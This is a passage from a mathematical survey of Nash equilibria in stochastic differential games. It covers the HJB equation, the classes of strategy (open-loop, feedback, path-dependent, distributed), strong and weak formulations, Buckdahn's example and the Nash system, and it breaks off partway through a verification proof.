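# Nash equilibria in stochastic differential games with finitely many players

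## A single controller of a random process

In a stochastic differential game, several players jointly steer a randomly moving system in continuous time, such as the positions of a missile and the aircraft it chases, or the wealth of competing investors. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can lower their own expected cost by changing strategy alone. When the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a stochastic optimal control problem, which has a single controller. Much of the theory of the game consists of solving these problems for all the players at once.

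### Origins

Rufus Isaacs began the study of differential games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute then working largely on military problems for the Air Force. In his account, quoted in MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, people at RAND kept proposing ways for a missile to pursue an aircraft, but the target could defeat each one with some manoeuvre. Isaacs concluded that he could not find the best pursuit without also asking for the best evasion. His first report, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. Fellow mathematicians told him "Too hard" and "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected the work. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) reports that he described the theory only in internal RAND papers and memoranda until his 1965 book. One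 of those memoranda, *Differential Games II* (1954), dealt with the definition of a differential game.

In the same years Richard Bellman, also at RAND, was developing dynamic programming, a method for problems with many successive decisions. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that comparing every possible sequence of decisions is often impractical even for a moderate number of stages, and is unnecessary because a rule that gives the present decision from the present state is enough. He used this idea to derive a partial differential equation for continuous problems without noise, but left aside continuous problems with noise because they raised open conceptual questions. Isaacs had independently arrived at the same principle and called it the "tenet of transition", as Bernhard (2015) recounts in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential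 Games*.

Isaacs's pursuit games had two players with exactly opposite aims. *Stochastic differential games* (Friedman, 1972) treated N players, each with their own cost function, who act on one noisy system until it leaves a bounded region or time runs out. Each player observes the system's state and chooses an action based on it. Friedman proved that an equilibrium exists using the theory of parabolic partial differential equations, a class that includes the heat equation.

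### Brownian motion and a controlled state

The noise in these models comes from Brownian motion, which can be pictured as a random walk in continuous time. Texas A&M University's course notes *Stochastic Optimal Control* (2023) trace the idea to Robert Brown, who noticed pollen particles moving at random in water, and its mathematical form to Norbert Wiener, hence the usual letter W. The process W starts at zero. Over any interval of length h, it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance h, independent of its past. A typical change therefore has size √h, which is far larger than h when h is small. For example, it is about 0.01 over an interval of length 0.0001. The path is continuous but too jagged to have a velocity, so the equations describe increments instead.

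A stochastic differential equation for a state X in R^n, with an action a, has the form

dX_t = b(t, X_t, a_t) dt + s(t, X_t) dW_t.

Over a short interval of length h, the state moves by roughly b times h plus s times the change in W. The function b is the drift and s is the volatility (a matrix if X or W has several components). Andersson (2025) explains in *An introduction to stochastic control and filtering* that in an engineering problem, the drift can come from Newton's laws and the volatility can represent vibrations. His example is a Segway, which falls over unless something actively controls it.

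The controller chooses a process a_t, which must be adapted, meaning that a_t depends only on the noise up to time t. Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, assumes that b and s change at most in proportion to a change in the state and that the control satisfies a mild integrability condition. These assumptions guarantee that the equation has exactly one solution X for each control.

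The controller wants to minimise the expected cost

J(a) = E[ ∫_0^T f(t, X_t, a_t) dt + g(X_T) ],

where f is a running cost, g is a terminal cost and T is a fixed final time. Usually either f penalises large actions or the actions must lie in a bounded set. Without one or the other, the controller could often do better and better by pushing harder and harder, and no optimum would exist.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

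Write u(t,x) for the value function, the lowest expected remaining cost from state x at time t. Bellman's principle relates u at time t to u a short time h later:

u(t,x) = inf E[ ∫_t^{t+h} f(r, X_r, a_r) dr + u(t+h, X_{t+h}) ],

where the infimum runs over the controls and X starts from x at time t. One half of this is easy. Whatever the controller does before t+h, the cost afterwards is at least u(t+h, X_{t+h}), by the definition of u. For the other half, the controller follows any control up to t+h, looks at where the state has landed, and from there follows a control that is within some small ε of optimal. Lacker notes a delicate point here. The controller picks a continuation separately for each landing point, and one needs a measurable selection theorem to show that the pieces fit together into a legitimate random process.

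The next step is to expand u(t+h, X_{t+h}) for small h. In ordinary calculus the first derivatives suffice, since the square of a small change is negligible. Brownian motion breaks this rule: a change in W of size √h has a square of size h, as large as the contribution of the drift. Itô's formula accounts for the extra term. With a one-dimensional state, and for any function φ(t,x) with one continuous derivative in time and two in space,

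φ(t+h, X_{t+h}) − φ(t, X_t) = ∫_t^{t+h} (∂_t φ + b ∂_x φ + ½ s² ∂_xx φ) dr + ∫_t^{t+h} s ∂_x φ dW_r.

The last integral has mean zero under suitable growth conditions, because each increment of W has mean zero given the past.

Andersson then derives the equation as follows. Suppose the controller uses a constant action v from t to t+h and behaves optimally afterwards. This may not be the best choice, so its expected cost is at least u(t,x). Replace u(t+h, X_{t+h}) by Itô's formula, cancel u(t,x), divide by h and let h shrink to zero. What remains is

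0 ≤ ∂_t u + ½ s² ∂_xx u + b(t,x,v) ∂_x u + f(t,x,v)

for every action v. An optimal action turns the inequality into an equality. The minimum of the right-hand side over v is therefore zero, and this is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. For a state in R^n it reads

∂_t u + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²u) + min_v { b(t,x,v)·∇u + f(t,x,v) } = 0, with u(T,x) = g(x).

Here ∇u is the gradient of u in x, D²u is the matrix of its second derivatives, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The expression in braces is the Hamiltonian. It adds the current cost of an action, f, to the rate at which the action changes the remaining cost by moving the state, b·∇u. A controller who knows ∇u can therefore find the best action at each instant by an ordinary minimisation over v. The equation is solved backwards in time from the known terminal cost.

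The second derivatives are outside the minimum because the action does not affect s. The equation is therefore linear in them, which makes it much more tractable. If the controller could also change the volatility, the second derivatives would move inside the minimum and the equation would become fully nonlinear.

This derivation took for granted that u is smooth and that an optimal control exists. The rigorous argument, the verification theorem, goes in the opposite direction. Start with a smooth function φ that solves the HJB equation and equals g at time T. Take any adapted control whatever, apply Itô's formula along the resulting path from t to T, and take expectations. Because φ solves the equation, its drift along the path is never less than −f, and so

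E[g(X_T)] ≥ φ(t,x) − E[ ∫_t^T f(r, X_r, a_r) dr ].

Rearranged, this means that φ(t,x) is at most the expected cost of any control. If the controller uses an action that minimises the Hamiltonian at each time and state, every inequality becomes an equality and the cost is exactly φ(t,x). So φ is the value function, and the minimising rule a(t,x) is optimal. A rule that gives the action from the time and the current state is a feedback rule, which many authors call a Markov control.

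The proof implicitly assumes two conditions: the state equation has a solution when the controller uses the feedback rule, and the dW integral has mean zero. Lacker identifies the mean-zero condition as the main technical gap in the short proof. One can close this gap by stopping the process when it exceeds a threshold and then raising the threshold. Andersson requires φ to grow at most polynomially, and the feedback rule to be locally Lipschitz and grow at most linearly in the state.

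The HJB equation need not have a smooth solution. It does have one if the noise acts in every coordinate and the coefficients satisfy further assumptions. In other cases, we can use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which makes sense of the equation at points where u has no derivative.

### Steering towards a fixed target

Lacker works out an example in which every step has a formula. A controller pushes a one-dimensional Brownian particle towards a target z and pays for the effort:

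dX_t = a_t dt + dW_t, J(a) = E[ ½ ∫_0^T a_t² dt + (λ/2)(X_T − z)² ].

The constant λ > 0 sets the price of missing the target relative to the price of effort. The Hamiltonian is a ∂_x u + ½a², which is smallest at a = −∂_x u, where it equals −½(∂_x u)². The HJB equation becomes

∂_t u + ½ ∂_xx u − ½ (∂_x u)² = 0, u(T,x) = (λ/2)(x − z)².

Since the terminal cost is quadratic, try u(t,x) = ½ p(t)(x − z)² + q(t). Substituting, and matching the terms with and without (x − z)², gives two ordinary differential equations: p′ = p² with p(T) = λ, and q′ = −½p with q(T) = 0. Their solutions are

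p(t) = 1/(1/λ + T − t), q(t) = ½ log(1 + λ(T − t)).

The optimal action −∂_x u is therefore

a(t,x) = (z − x)/(1/λ + T − t).

The push always points towards the target, and its strength is proportional to the distance. At a given distance, the push gets stronger as time runs out. The verification theorem applies because u is smooth and the rule is linear in x.

Feedback lowers the expected cost. Suppose T = 1, λ = 1, the process starts at 0 and the target is 1. Doing nothing gives an expected cost of 1. The best schedule that ignores the noise is a constant push of ½, which gives 0.75. The feedback rule gives ¼ + ½ log 2, or about 0.60. Without noise, the minimum cost would be 0.25, so the logarithmic term q is the extra cost due to randomness, which the controller can reduce by reacting but cannot remove.

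As λ grows, the rule approaches (z − x)/(T − t), and the controlled state becomes a Brownian bridge, a Brownian motion conditioned to end at z. Hitting the target exactly requires infinite expected effort. A control that always brings the state to z incurs no terminal penalty, so its expected effort is at least u(0,x) for every λ, and the logarithm in u grows without bound as λ increases.

### Open-loop plans and feedback rules

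The optimal action in the example also has a second form. Solving the state equation under the feedback rule, from a start at x_0, gives

a_t = (z − x_0)/(1/λ + T) − ∫_0^t dW_r/(1/λ + T − r).

This is an open-loop control because it gives the action as a function of time and the noise so far, not of the state. Along the optimal path, the two formulas give the same action at every moment and the same cost.

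In most problems with one controller, open-loop controls and feedback rules achieve the same optimal value. Any feedback rule generates an open-loop control, since one can insert the state into the rule and record the resulting actions. Open-loop controls can therefore do at least as well as feedback rules. When the HJB equation has a smooth solution, they can do no better, because the verification theorem compares the optimal feedback rule with every adapted control. *Scalable Pontryagin-Guided Adjoint-to-Control Recovery for Constrained Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (2026) points out that this equality of values does not imply that every optimal open-loop control comes from a feedback rule.

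Even without a smooth solution, one can often replace an open-loop control by a feedback rule whose expected cost is no higher. *Mimicking and Conditional Control with Hard Killing* (Carmona and Lacker, 2024) uses such a replacement for a harder problem, in which the cost counts only paths that have not yet left a given region. In the ordinary problem, with drift equal to the action, the feedback rule is E[a_t | X_t = x], the average of the open-loop control a_t over all histories that lead to the current state x. The mimicking theorem gives a process that follows this rule and has the same distribution as X at each single time, so the expected terminal cost is unchanged. If f is convex in the action, averaging the action does not raise the expected running cost, by Jensen's inequality. The theorem also helps prove that optimal feedback rules exist, as *Superposition and mimicking theorems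 for conditional McKean-Vlasov equations* (2020) describes. One first finds an optimal control that may use extra randomness, then removes the randomness by averaging.

All of this depends on the controller being alone. Suppose that in the numerical example an outsider shifts the particle by 0.5 towards the target at time ½. The feedback rule immediately reduces the push by 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The open-loop control does not change, because it depends only on W, which the shift does not affect. In a game, the outsider is another player, who can foresee which of these two responses a change in their own strategy will cause.

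## Strategies and the definition of equilibrium

Suppose N players steer one state X in R^n. Player i chooses actions a^i_t from a set A^i, and all the actions together enter the drift:

dX_t = b(t, X_t, a^1_t, ..., a^N_t) dt + s(t, X_t) dW_t.

Player i wants to minimise

J^i(a^1, ..., a^N) = E[ ∫_0^T f^i(t, X_t, a^1_t, ..., a^N_t) dt + g^i(X_T) ].

The other players can affect this cost directly, because their actions may appear in f^i, or indirectly, by moving the state.

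In many models each player has a private state X^i in R^d, such as an investor's wealth or a vehicle's position. The common state X = (X^1, ..., X^N) then lists all the private states, so n = Nd. Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli (2025), in *A non-asymptotic approach to stochastic differential games with many players under semi-monotonicity*, use the simple dynamics

dX^i_t = a^i_t dt + √(2σ) dW^i_t + √(2σ_0) dW^0_t,

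where W^i disturbs only player i and the common noise W^0 disturbs everyone. Player i pays for their own effort and for a function of all the positions, so the players interact only through their costs. The same holds in Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games*, where each player has a preferred position for every participant and pays a quadratic penalty when the participants are elsewhere.

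### Four classes of strategy

An open-loop strategy is a process a^i_t with values in A^i that is adapted to the noise and may also depend on the initial state if that is random. In the full-information version that Cohen and Jian use, each player's strategy may depend on the past of every component of W, including the noise in the other players' private states.

A feedback strategy for player i is a measurable function a^i(t,x) of time t and the state x in R^n. Player i's action at time t is a^i(t, X_t).

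A path-dependent strategy for player i is a measurable function a^i(t,x) of time t and an entire path x, such that a^i(t,x) = a^i(t,y) whenever the paths x and y agree up to time t. The player's action at time t can therefore depend on the path's history up to t, but not on its later values.

A distributed strategy is a measurable function a^i(t, x^i) of time and the player's own state, so it makes sense only in games with private states. Lam and Mészáros (2026), in *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls*, point out that when all players use such strategies, have independent initial states and face no common noise, their private states remain independent.

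Authors often use "closed-loop" for both feedback and path-dependent strategies. According to *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018), engineers call the former "feedback perfect state" and the latter "closed-loop perfect state".

Every distributed strategy is a feedback strategy, and every feedback strategy is a path-dependent strategy that does not depend on past states. Once all players' feedback strategies are fixed, recording each player's actions gives a profile of open-loop strategies, as it does for a single controller. One player's feedback strategy alone does not determine an action process, because the state X depends on every player's actions.

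### The Nash inequality

Fix one of the four classes. Write a^{-i} for the strategies of everyone except player i. A profile (a^1, ..., a^N) is a Nash equilibrium in that class if

J^i(a^i, a^{-i}) ≤ J^i(β, a^{-i})

for every player i and every strategy β of player i in the same class. It is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if the inequality holds after adding ε to the right-hand side.

The inequality looks the same for every class, but the right-hand side does not mean the same thing. In the open-loop class, the other players' actions a^j_t remain the same random processes after player i deviates. In the feedback class, the functions a^j(t,x) stay the same, and one has to solve the state equation again:

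dX'_t = b(t, X'_t, a^1(t, X'_t), ..., β(t, X'_t), ..., a^N(t, X'_t)) dt + s(t, X'_t) dW_t.

Player j now takes the action a^j(t, X'_t), which usually differs from a^j(t, X_t).

Suppose two players control a one-dimensional state with dX_t = (a^1_t + a^2_t) dt + dW_t. Player 1 does nothing, and player 2 pulls the state towards zero with the rule a^2(t,x) = −x. Player 1 then deviates to a constant push of 1. If player 2's strategy is the rule, the deviation displaces the state from its old path by D, where D′ = 1 − D, so D = 1 − e^{−t}. This is 0.95 at time 3 and never exceeds 1. If player 2's strategy is instead the control process that the rule generated before the deviation, player 2 does not react to the push, and the displacement at time 3 is 3. A deviation that improves player 1's payoff against the process may therefore fail to do so against the rule.

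An equilibrium in one class of strategies need not be an equilibrium in another. Sun and Yong (2019), in *Linear–quadratic stochastic two-person nonzero-sum differential games*, studied two players with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They found that the actions in an open-loop equilibrium can sometimes be written as a function of the current state, but that this function can differ from the one in the closed-loop equilibrium. In zero-sum games the two functions agree, provided both equilibria exist.

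Feedback and path-dependent equilibria are more closely related. In a feedback equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another feedback strategy, but a player might do better with a strategy that also uses the past. Lacker's convergence paper shows that this cannot happen in games with private states, bounded coefficients and nondegenerate noise, under a convexity condition, so every feedback equilibrium of such a game is also a path-dependent equilibrium. The convexity condition holds, for example, if the drift is affine and the running cost is convex in the player's own action. The result is plausible because a player whose opponents all use feedback strategies faces a single-player control problem, where memory usually brings no benefit.

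Letting strategies depend on past states, not only the current one, can add equilibria. *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums* (2020) contains a two-player example in discrete time in which the state is random at time 1 but always reaches the same point at time 2. If strategies depend only on the current state, the game has just two equilibria, with values (0, 1/4) and (1/4, 0). If players can also remember the state at time 1, they can use it to coordinate their later actions, which gives an equilibrium with a different pair of values. Memory also allows equilibria that rely on threats to punish deviations.

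A distributed equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. Lam and Mészáros note that no player can gain by deviating to another process adapted to their own noise and initial state. A player may still gain by switching to a strategy that also uses the other players' positions. If the game has no noise and the initial states are known, players learn nothing more by observing each other, so distributed and open-loop equilibria coincide.

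### Solving the state equation after a deviation

The cost J^i(β, a^{-i}) exists only if the state equation has a solution under the new profile. For open-loop strategies, the standard Lipschitz condition on b and s, uniform over the actions, is usually enough to guarantee a solution. But feedback rules can jump from one action to another, and then the Lipschitz condition fails.

If a state x without noise moves right at speed 1 when x < 0 and left at speed 1 when x ≥ 0, its equation has no solution starting from 0. The state cannot stay at 0, because its velocity there is −1, and it cannot move to the left of 0, because its velocity there is +1.

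Noise solves this problem if it has constant strength in every direction and the drift is a bounded measurable function of time and the current state. A theorem of Veretennikov then gives exactly one solution for each path of W. Lacker's convergence paper uses this theorem to allow every measurable feedback rule with values in a compact set. Cirant and colleagues allow unbounded actions but require |a^i(t,x)| to grow at most linearly in x. Cohen and Jian, who allow the volatility to depend on the state and possibly vanish, also require the rules to be Lipschitz in x.

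In his lecture notes, Lacker instead calls a whole profile admissible if the state equation has a unique solution from every starting point, and tests an equilibrium only against deviations that keep the profile admissible. This definition covers more games, but it makes one player's available deviations depend on the other players' strategies. In principle, a profile could then count as an equilibrium because the definition excludes every deviation that would benefit a player.

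### Equilibrium from one starting point or from all of them

The Nash inequality above compares expected costs from a single initial state. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) defines both open-loop and closed-loop equilibrium in this way. For feedback strategies, Cohen and Jian require the inequality to hold for the game started at every time t and from every state x, with the same strategies restricted to the remaining time. They call a profile that meets this condition a Markov-perfect equilibrium, which corresponds to subgame perfection in sequential games.

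From a fixed starting point, some states may occur only if a player deviates. At those states, another player's rule can prescribe an action which that player would not want to carry out, and the prospect of that action may deter the deviation. A Markov-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because each player's rule must be a best response from every state.

The two definitions nearly agree if the noise is nondegenerate, but they can differ greatly without noise. With nondegenerate noise, the state enters every region with positive probability at every later time, so a rule that is a poor response on some region raises the expected cost from the original starting point.

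An open-loop equilibrium depends on the initial time and state, so Sun and Yong define it for one such pair, but require that a closed-loop strategy not depend on the initial state. If no player deviates, the rest of an open-loop equilibrium is still an equilibrium from the state reached, since otherwise some player could have improved the original plan. If players keep to their plans after a deviation, those plans are generally no longer best responses to one another.

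### Strong and weak formulations

In the strong formulation, used so far, the noise W is given and the strategies determine the state from it. In the weak formulation, the possible paths of the state are given and the strategies determine their probability distribution.

Possamaï, Touzi and Zhang (2018), in *Zero-sum path-dependent stochastic differential games in weak formulation*, describe the construction for games in which no player controls the volatility. Start with a state that has no drift, dX_t = s(t, X_t) dW_t, under a probability measure P_0, and suppose that the matrix s is invertible. Strategies are functions of the path of X. For a given profile, let

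λ_t = s(t, X_t)^{−1} b(t, X_t, a^1(t,X), ..., a^N(t,X)),

and define a new probability measure P^a by multiplying the probability of each path by the weight

exp( ∫_0^T λ_t · dW_t − ½ ∫_0^T |λ_t|² dt ).

Girsanov's theorem states that, if λ is bounded, the process W^a_t = W_t − ∫_0^t λ_r dr is a Brownian motion under P^a. Replacing dW_t by dW^a_t + λ_t dt in the equation for X gives

dX_t = b(t, X_t, a^1(t,X), ..., a^N(t,X)) dt + s(t, X_t) dW^a_t,

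which is the controlled state equation with a different Brownian motion.

One can check this by hand for a one-dimensional state with s = 1 and a constant drift c. Under P_0, the final state has a normal density proportional to exp(−x²/2T). The weight is exp(cx − c²T/2). Their product is proportional to exp(−(x − cT)²/2T), a normal density with mean cT, which is the density the final state would have if it moved with drift c.

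The advantage is that every bounded measurable strategy, however irregular and with any amount of memory, leads to a solution of the state equation, so no deviation has to be excluded. But s must be invertible, and every profile must give positive probability to the same events. For example, no strategy can make the state hit a chosen point with certainty, because P_0 gives that event probability zero.

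Possamaï and colleagues also give an example in which an optimum exists in the weak formulation but not in the strong one. Only one player has any influence, and this player controls the volatility a_t in dX_t = a_t dW_t, with a_t between 1 and 2 and X_0 = 0. The cost reduces to E[ ∫_0^T (a_t − ζ(X_t))² dt ], where ζ is a function constructed by Martin Barlow. The lowest possible cost is 0, and only the choice a_t = ζ(X_t) could attain it. But the equation dX_t = ζ(X_t) dW_t has no solution that is a function of the given W. It does have a solution for a suitably constructed Brownian motion, which is all the weak formulation requires.

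The term "open-loop" loses much of its meaning in the weak formulation. Under P_0, when s is Lipschitz, the paths of X and W contain the same information, so a function of the driving noise is also a function of the state's past. When one player deviates, the others keep the same functions of X and therefore respond to the deviation. *Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games* (2021) proves that a closed-loop equilibrium is also an open-loop equilibrium in its weak formulation.

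### Buckdahn's example

Rainer Buckdahn devised a small game in which the class of strategies decides whether an equilibrium exists. Pham and Zhang (2012), in *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation*, included it after he told them of it, and Lacker's lecture notes give a simpler version. Two players move along a line:

dX^1_t = α_t dt + σ dW^1_t, dX^2_t = β_t dt + σ dW^2_t.

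Both players start at 0 and choose speeds in [−1, 1], and W^1 and W^2 are independent. The payoff is the expected distance between them at time T, J(α, β) = E|X^1_T − X^2_T|. Player 1 maximizes J and player 2 minimizes it, so their costs are −J and J.

In a zero-sum game like this, one can compare two orders of play. If player 1 announces a strategy and player 2 responds to it, the best that player 1 can secure is the lower value, sup_α inf_β J(α, β). If player 2 has to announce first, the result is the upper value, inf_β sup_α J(α, β), which is at least as large. The game has a value if the two are equal. At a Nash equilibrium (α*, β*) they must be, because

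inf_β sup_α J ≤ sup_α J(α, β*) = J(α*, β*) = inf_β J(α*, β) ≤ sup_α inf_β J.

A game without a value therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

We first consider open-loop strategies. If player 1 announces a process α, player 2 can copy it by choosing β = α. The drifts then cancel, and the final gap X^1_T − X^2_T equals σ(W^1_T − W^2_T), which is normal with mean zero and variance 2σ²T. Its mean absolute value is 2σ√(T/π). This holds for every α, so the lower value is at most 2σ√(T/π).

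Now let player 2 announce β. Player 1 computes m = E[X^2_T], which does not depend on α because β is a fixed process. Player 1 then moves at full speed away from m for the whole game, with α = −1 if m > 0 and α = 1 otherwise. This gives |E[X^1_T − X^2_T]| = T + |m|. By Jensen's inequality, the expected final distance is at least T + |m|, so the upper value is at least T.

Hence the open-loop game has no value if 2σ√(T/π) < T, that is, if σ < ½√(πT). With T = 1 and σ = 0.5, the lower value is at most about 0.56 and the upper value is at least 1. If σ ≥ ½√(πT), these bounds do not determine whether the game has a value.

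Pham and Zhang let player 2 move at speeds up to 2 and allow an initial gap of at most T. Their threshold is √(T/2) instead of ½√(πT) because they use √(2T) as the mean of |W^1_T − W^2_T|. This is the root mean square, which is larger than the mean, so their conclusion holds but covers a smaller range of σ. Possamaï and colleagues square the distance and let the two noises have correlation ρ. The lower value is then at most 2(1 − ρ)σ²T and the upper value at least T², so as ρ approaches 1, the open-loop game has no value even at increasingly high noise levels.

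With feedback strategies, the game does have a value. Let v(t, x_1, x_2) be the expected final distance from given positions under optimal play. At each instant player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises α ∂_1 v + β ∂_2 v, so α = sign(∂_1 v) and β = −sign(∂_2 v). Lacker's lecture notes omit the minus sign, which would make player 2 run away from player 1. Only the gap D = x_1 − x_2 matters, so ∂_2 v = −∂_1 v, and both rules become sign(D). Player 1 flees, player 2 follows at the same speed, and the gap changes only through the noise. This gives

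v(t, x_1, x_2) = E| x_1 − x_2 + σ√(2(T − t)) Z |,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The equation for v contains the terms |∂_1 v| − |∂_2 v|, and Lacker's notes suggest that these absolute values will prevent a smooth solution. Here they cancel, what remains is a heat equation, and v is smooth before time T whenever σ > 0.

Itô's formula shows that the rules form an equilibrium. For arbitrary α and β, the drift of v along the path is ∂_1 v (α − β), and ∂_1 v has the same sign as D. The drift is therefore never positive if player 2 follows, with β = sign(D), whatever player 1 does, and never negative if player 1 flees, with α = sign(D), whatever player 2 does. So neither player can gain by deviating, and the value of the feedback game is v(0,0,0) = 2σ√(T/π). The rules are discontinuous at D = 0, but Veretennikov's theorem ensures that the state equation still has a solution after any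 deviation.

In this equilibrium, both players' actions are given by the process sign(W^1_t − W^2_t). If both players use this process as an open-loop strategy, they are not in equilibrium when σ is below the threshold, because player 1 can gain by switching to a constant speed of 1. Player 2's process has mean zero at every time, so the expected signed gap becomes T and the expected distance is at least T. With T = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expected distance rises from 0.56 to at least 1. Against the feedback rule, player 1 gains nothing from this switch, because player 2 would follow.

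Pham and Zhang give a similar explanation of why the weak formulation succeeds on this example. In that formulation, β is a function of both positions, so E[X^2_T] depends on α, and player 1 can no longer compute it before choosing a direction. At a single instant, the order in which the players choose does not affect α ∂_1 v + β ∂_2 v, because it is a sum of separate terms, so these choices do not cause the difficulty in open loop.

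The literature on zero-sum games most often uses a different remedy, which Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis extended from deterministic to stochastic games. One player chooses a control process, and the other chooses a map that assigns a response to each such process without using its future values. This restores the value under suitable conditions, but it treats the two players asymmetrically. Possamaï and colleagues also object that the map takes the opponent's entire random process as its input, while in practice a player sees at most the one course of action that the opponent actually takes. Lacker, in his lecture notes, considers feedback strategies the easiest notion to extend to games with N players.

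### Which class suits which players

*Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games* observes that in most games players respond to the participants' positions rather than to the underlying noise. For example, a firm can see its rivals' prices but not the shocks behind them. This is a reason to doubt that open-loop strategies literally describe how players behave.

If s is invertible, a player who observes the state and knows everyone's plan can reconstruct the noise from dW_t = s^{−1}(dX_t − b dt), but the reconstruction is correct only while everyone keeps to the plan. If a rival deviates, the player mistakes the deviation for noise and reacts to it. The player's strategy therefore actually depends on the path of the state.

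Open-loop strategies are more plausible for players who cannot observe the state or who have committed in advance, for instance by ordering equipment years before using it. The University of Padua lecture slides *Differential games* recommend open-loop strategies when information is inaccessible or irrelevant, and feedback strategies when players can deviate from what they have declared.

Feedback strategies require more observation, since each player must know the whole current state, including every other player's private state. But if the equilibrium is Markov-perfect, players don't need to commit to their strategies, because none of them will want to deviate later. The main objection to feedback strategies is that actions can depend only on the current state, not on past behaviour. This is reasonable if the current state contains everything that affects future costs, but competitors who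 meet repeatedly do hold past behaviour against one another. Path-dependent strategies can represent this, although allowing them usually leads to many more equilibria and therefore less specific predictions.

Distributed strategies require the least information, which makes them natural for a large population in which each member can measure only their own position. They work best when interactions are weak, because a player then loses little by ignoring any one of the others. Many real situations lie in between. Basar's (2024) tutorial slides on games over networks list players who receive noisy measurements of the state, communicate over links that sometimes fail, pay for each observation or have limited memory.

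## The system of equations behind a feedback equilibrium, with one game solved in full

Once the other players' feedback rules are fixed, the drift and player i's running cost depend only on t, x and player i's own action. Write (v, a^{-i}(t,x)) for the actions at (t,x) when player i takes the action v and the others follow their rules. Player i's value function u^i then satisfies the HJB equation

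∂_t u^i + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²u^i) + min_v { b(t, x, v, a^{-i}(t,x))·∇u^i + f^i(t, x, v, a^{-i}(t,x)) } = 0, with u^i(T,x) = g^i(x).

On its own, this equation gives player i's best response to the other players' rules. In an equilibrium, each player's rule is a best response to the others', so all N equations must hold at once. The equations are linked because the rule that attains the minimum in one appears in the coefficients of all the others.

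### A static game at every time and state

Write the Hamiltonian of player i as

h^i(t, x, p, a) = b(t, x, a)·p + f^i(t, x, a),

where a = (a^1, ..., a^N) lists everyone's actions. Now fix t, x and the gradients p^i = ∇u^i(t,x). What remains is an ordinary game in which each player chooses one action, and player i's cost is h^i(t, x, p^i, a). The actions that the equilibrium rules prescribe at (t,x) must form a Nash equilibrium of this static game.

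The gradients are unknown until the equations have been solved, so one needs an equilibrium of the static game for every possible list of gradients. The generalised Isaacs condition requires this. It holds if there are measurable functions α^i(t, x, p^1, ..., p^N) with values in A^i such that, for every player i and every action v in A^i,

h^i(t, x, p^i, α) ≤ h^i(t, x, p^i, (v, α^{-i})).

Each α^i may depend on all N gradients, because player i's best action can depend on player j's action, which depends on p^j. Substituting α into the HJB equations gives the Nash system:

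∂_t u^i + ½ tr(s sᵀ D²u^i) + h^i(t, x, ∇u^i, α(t, x, ∇u^1, ..., ∇u^N)) = 0, u^i(T,x) = g^i(x), for i = 1, ..., N.

Every equation has the same second-order part, which involves only that equation's own unknown. The equations are coupled only through first derivatives. Bardi and Feleqi (2015), in *Nonlinear Elliptic Systems and Mean Field Games*, trace this approach to Friedman and credit Bensoussan and Frehse with the first systematic study of such systems.

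In a two-player zero-sum game, u^2 = −u^1, so one equation is enough. The static game is also zero-sum, so it has an equilibrium only if it has a value. This requirement is Isaacs's original condition. *Regularity of Nash payoffs of Markovian nonzero-sum stochastic differential games* (Hamadene and Mannucci, 2017) describes the generalised condition as its analogue.

### Static games with no equilibrium or with several

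The condition can fail even in a small game. Let two players, each choosing actions from {−1, 1}, control dX_t = a^1_t a^2_t dt + dW_t from X_0 = 0. There are no running costs, and the terminal costs are X_T for player 1 and −X_T for player 2. If the gradients are p^1 = 1 and p^2 = −1, the static costs are a^1 a^2 and −a^1 a^2. Player 1 wants the two actions to differ and player 2 wants them to match, so no pair of actions is an equilibrium.

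The differential game has no feedback equilibrium either. Player 1 can respond to any rule player 2 uses by taking the opposite action in every state, which makes the expected final state −T, and player 2 can respond to any rule player 1 uses by copying it, which makes the expected final state T. In an equilibrium neither player could improve, so the expected final state would have to be both −T and T.

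Now let the actions range over the whole interval [−1, 1] and let both players minimize the expected value of X_T. With p^1 = p^2 = 1, the static game has three equilibria: (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The Nash system depends on which one α selects. If α always selects (0, 0), the system has the solution u^1 = u^2 = x. If α selects (1, −1) whenever both gradients equal 1, it has the solution u^1 = u^2 = x − (T − t). Both solutions correspond to equilibria of the differential game. In the first, neither player can move the state while the other plays 0, although both would do better by coordinating.

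If the players also control the noise, the second derivatives enter the static game. Sun and Yong give an example with dX = (a^1 + a^2) dt + (a^1 − a^2) dW, in which both players minimise E[X_T²]. Given a first derivative p and a second derivative P > 0, both static costs are p(a^1 + a^2) + ½P(a^1 − a^2)². Player 1's best reply is a^2 − p/P, and player 2's is a^1 − p/P. Both can hold only if p = 0, and then every pair with a^1 = a^2 is an equilibrium. Sun and Yong prove that this game has no closed-loop equilibrium, although it has open-loop equilibria in which the players use equal controls and bring the state to zero.

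### The verification theorem

The following theorem extends the single-player verification argument to N players. Suppose that

- the generalised Isaacs condition holds,
- u^1, ..., u^N solve the Nash system and have one continuous derivative in time and two in space,
- the state equation has a unique solution when every player uses the rule a*^i(t,x) = α^i(t, x, ∇u^1(t,x), ..., ∇u^N(t,x)).

Suppose also that the dW integrals have mean zero, as in the single-player theorem. Then (a*^1, ..., a*^N) is a Nash equilibrium from every starting time and state, and u^i(t,x) is player i's expected cost from (t,x).

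To prove it, let player i deviate to a rule β while the others keep their rules, and let X′ be the resulting state, started from x at time t. Itô's formula gives

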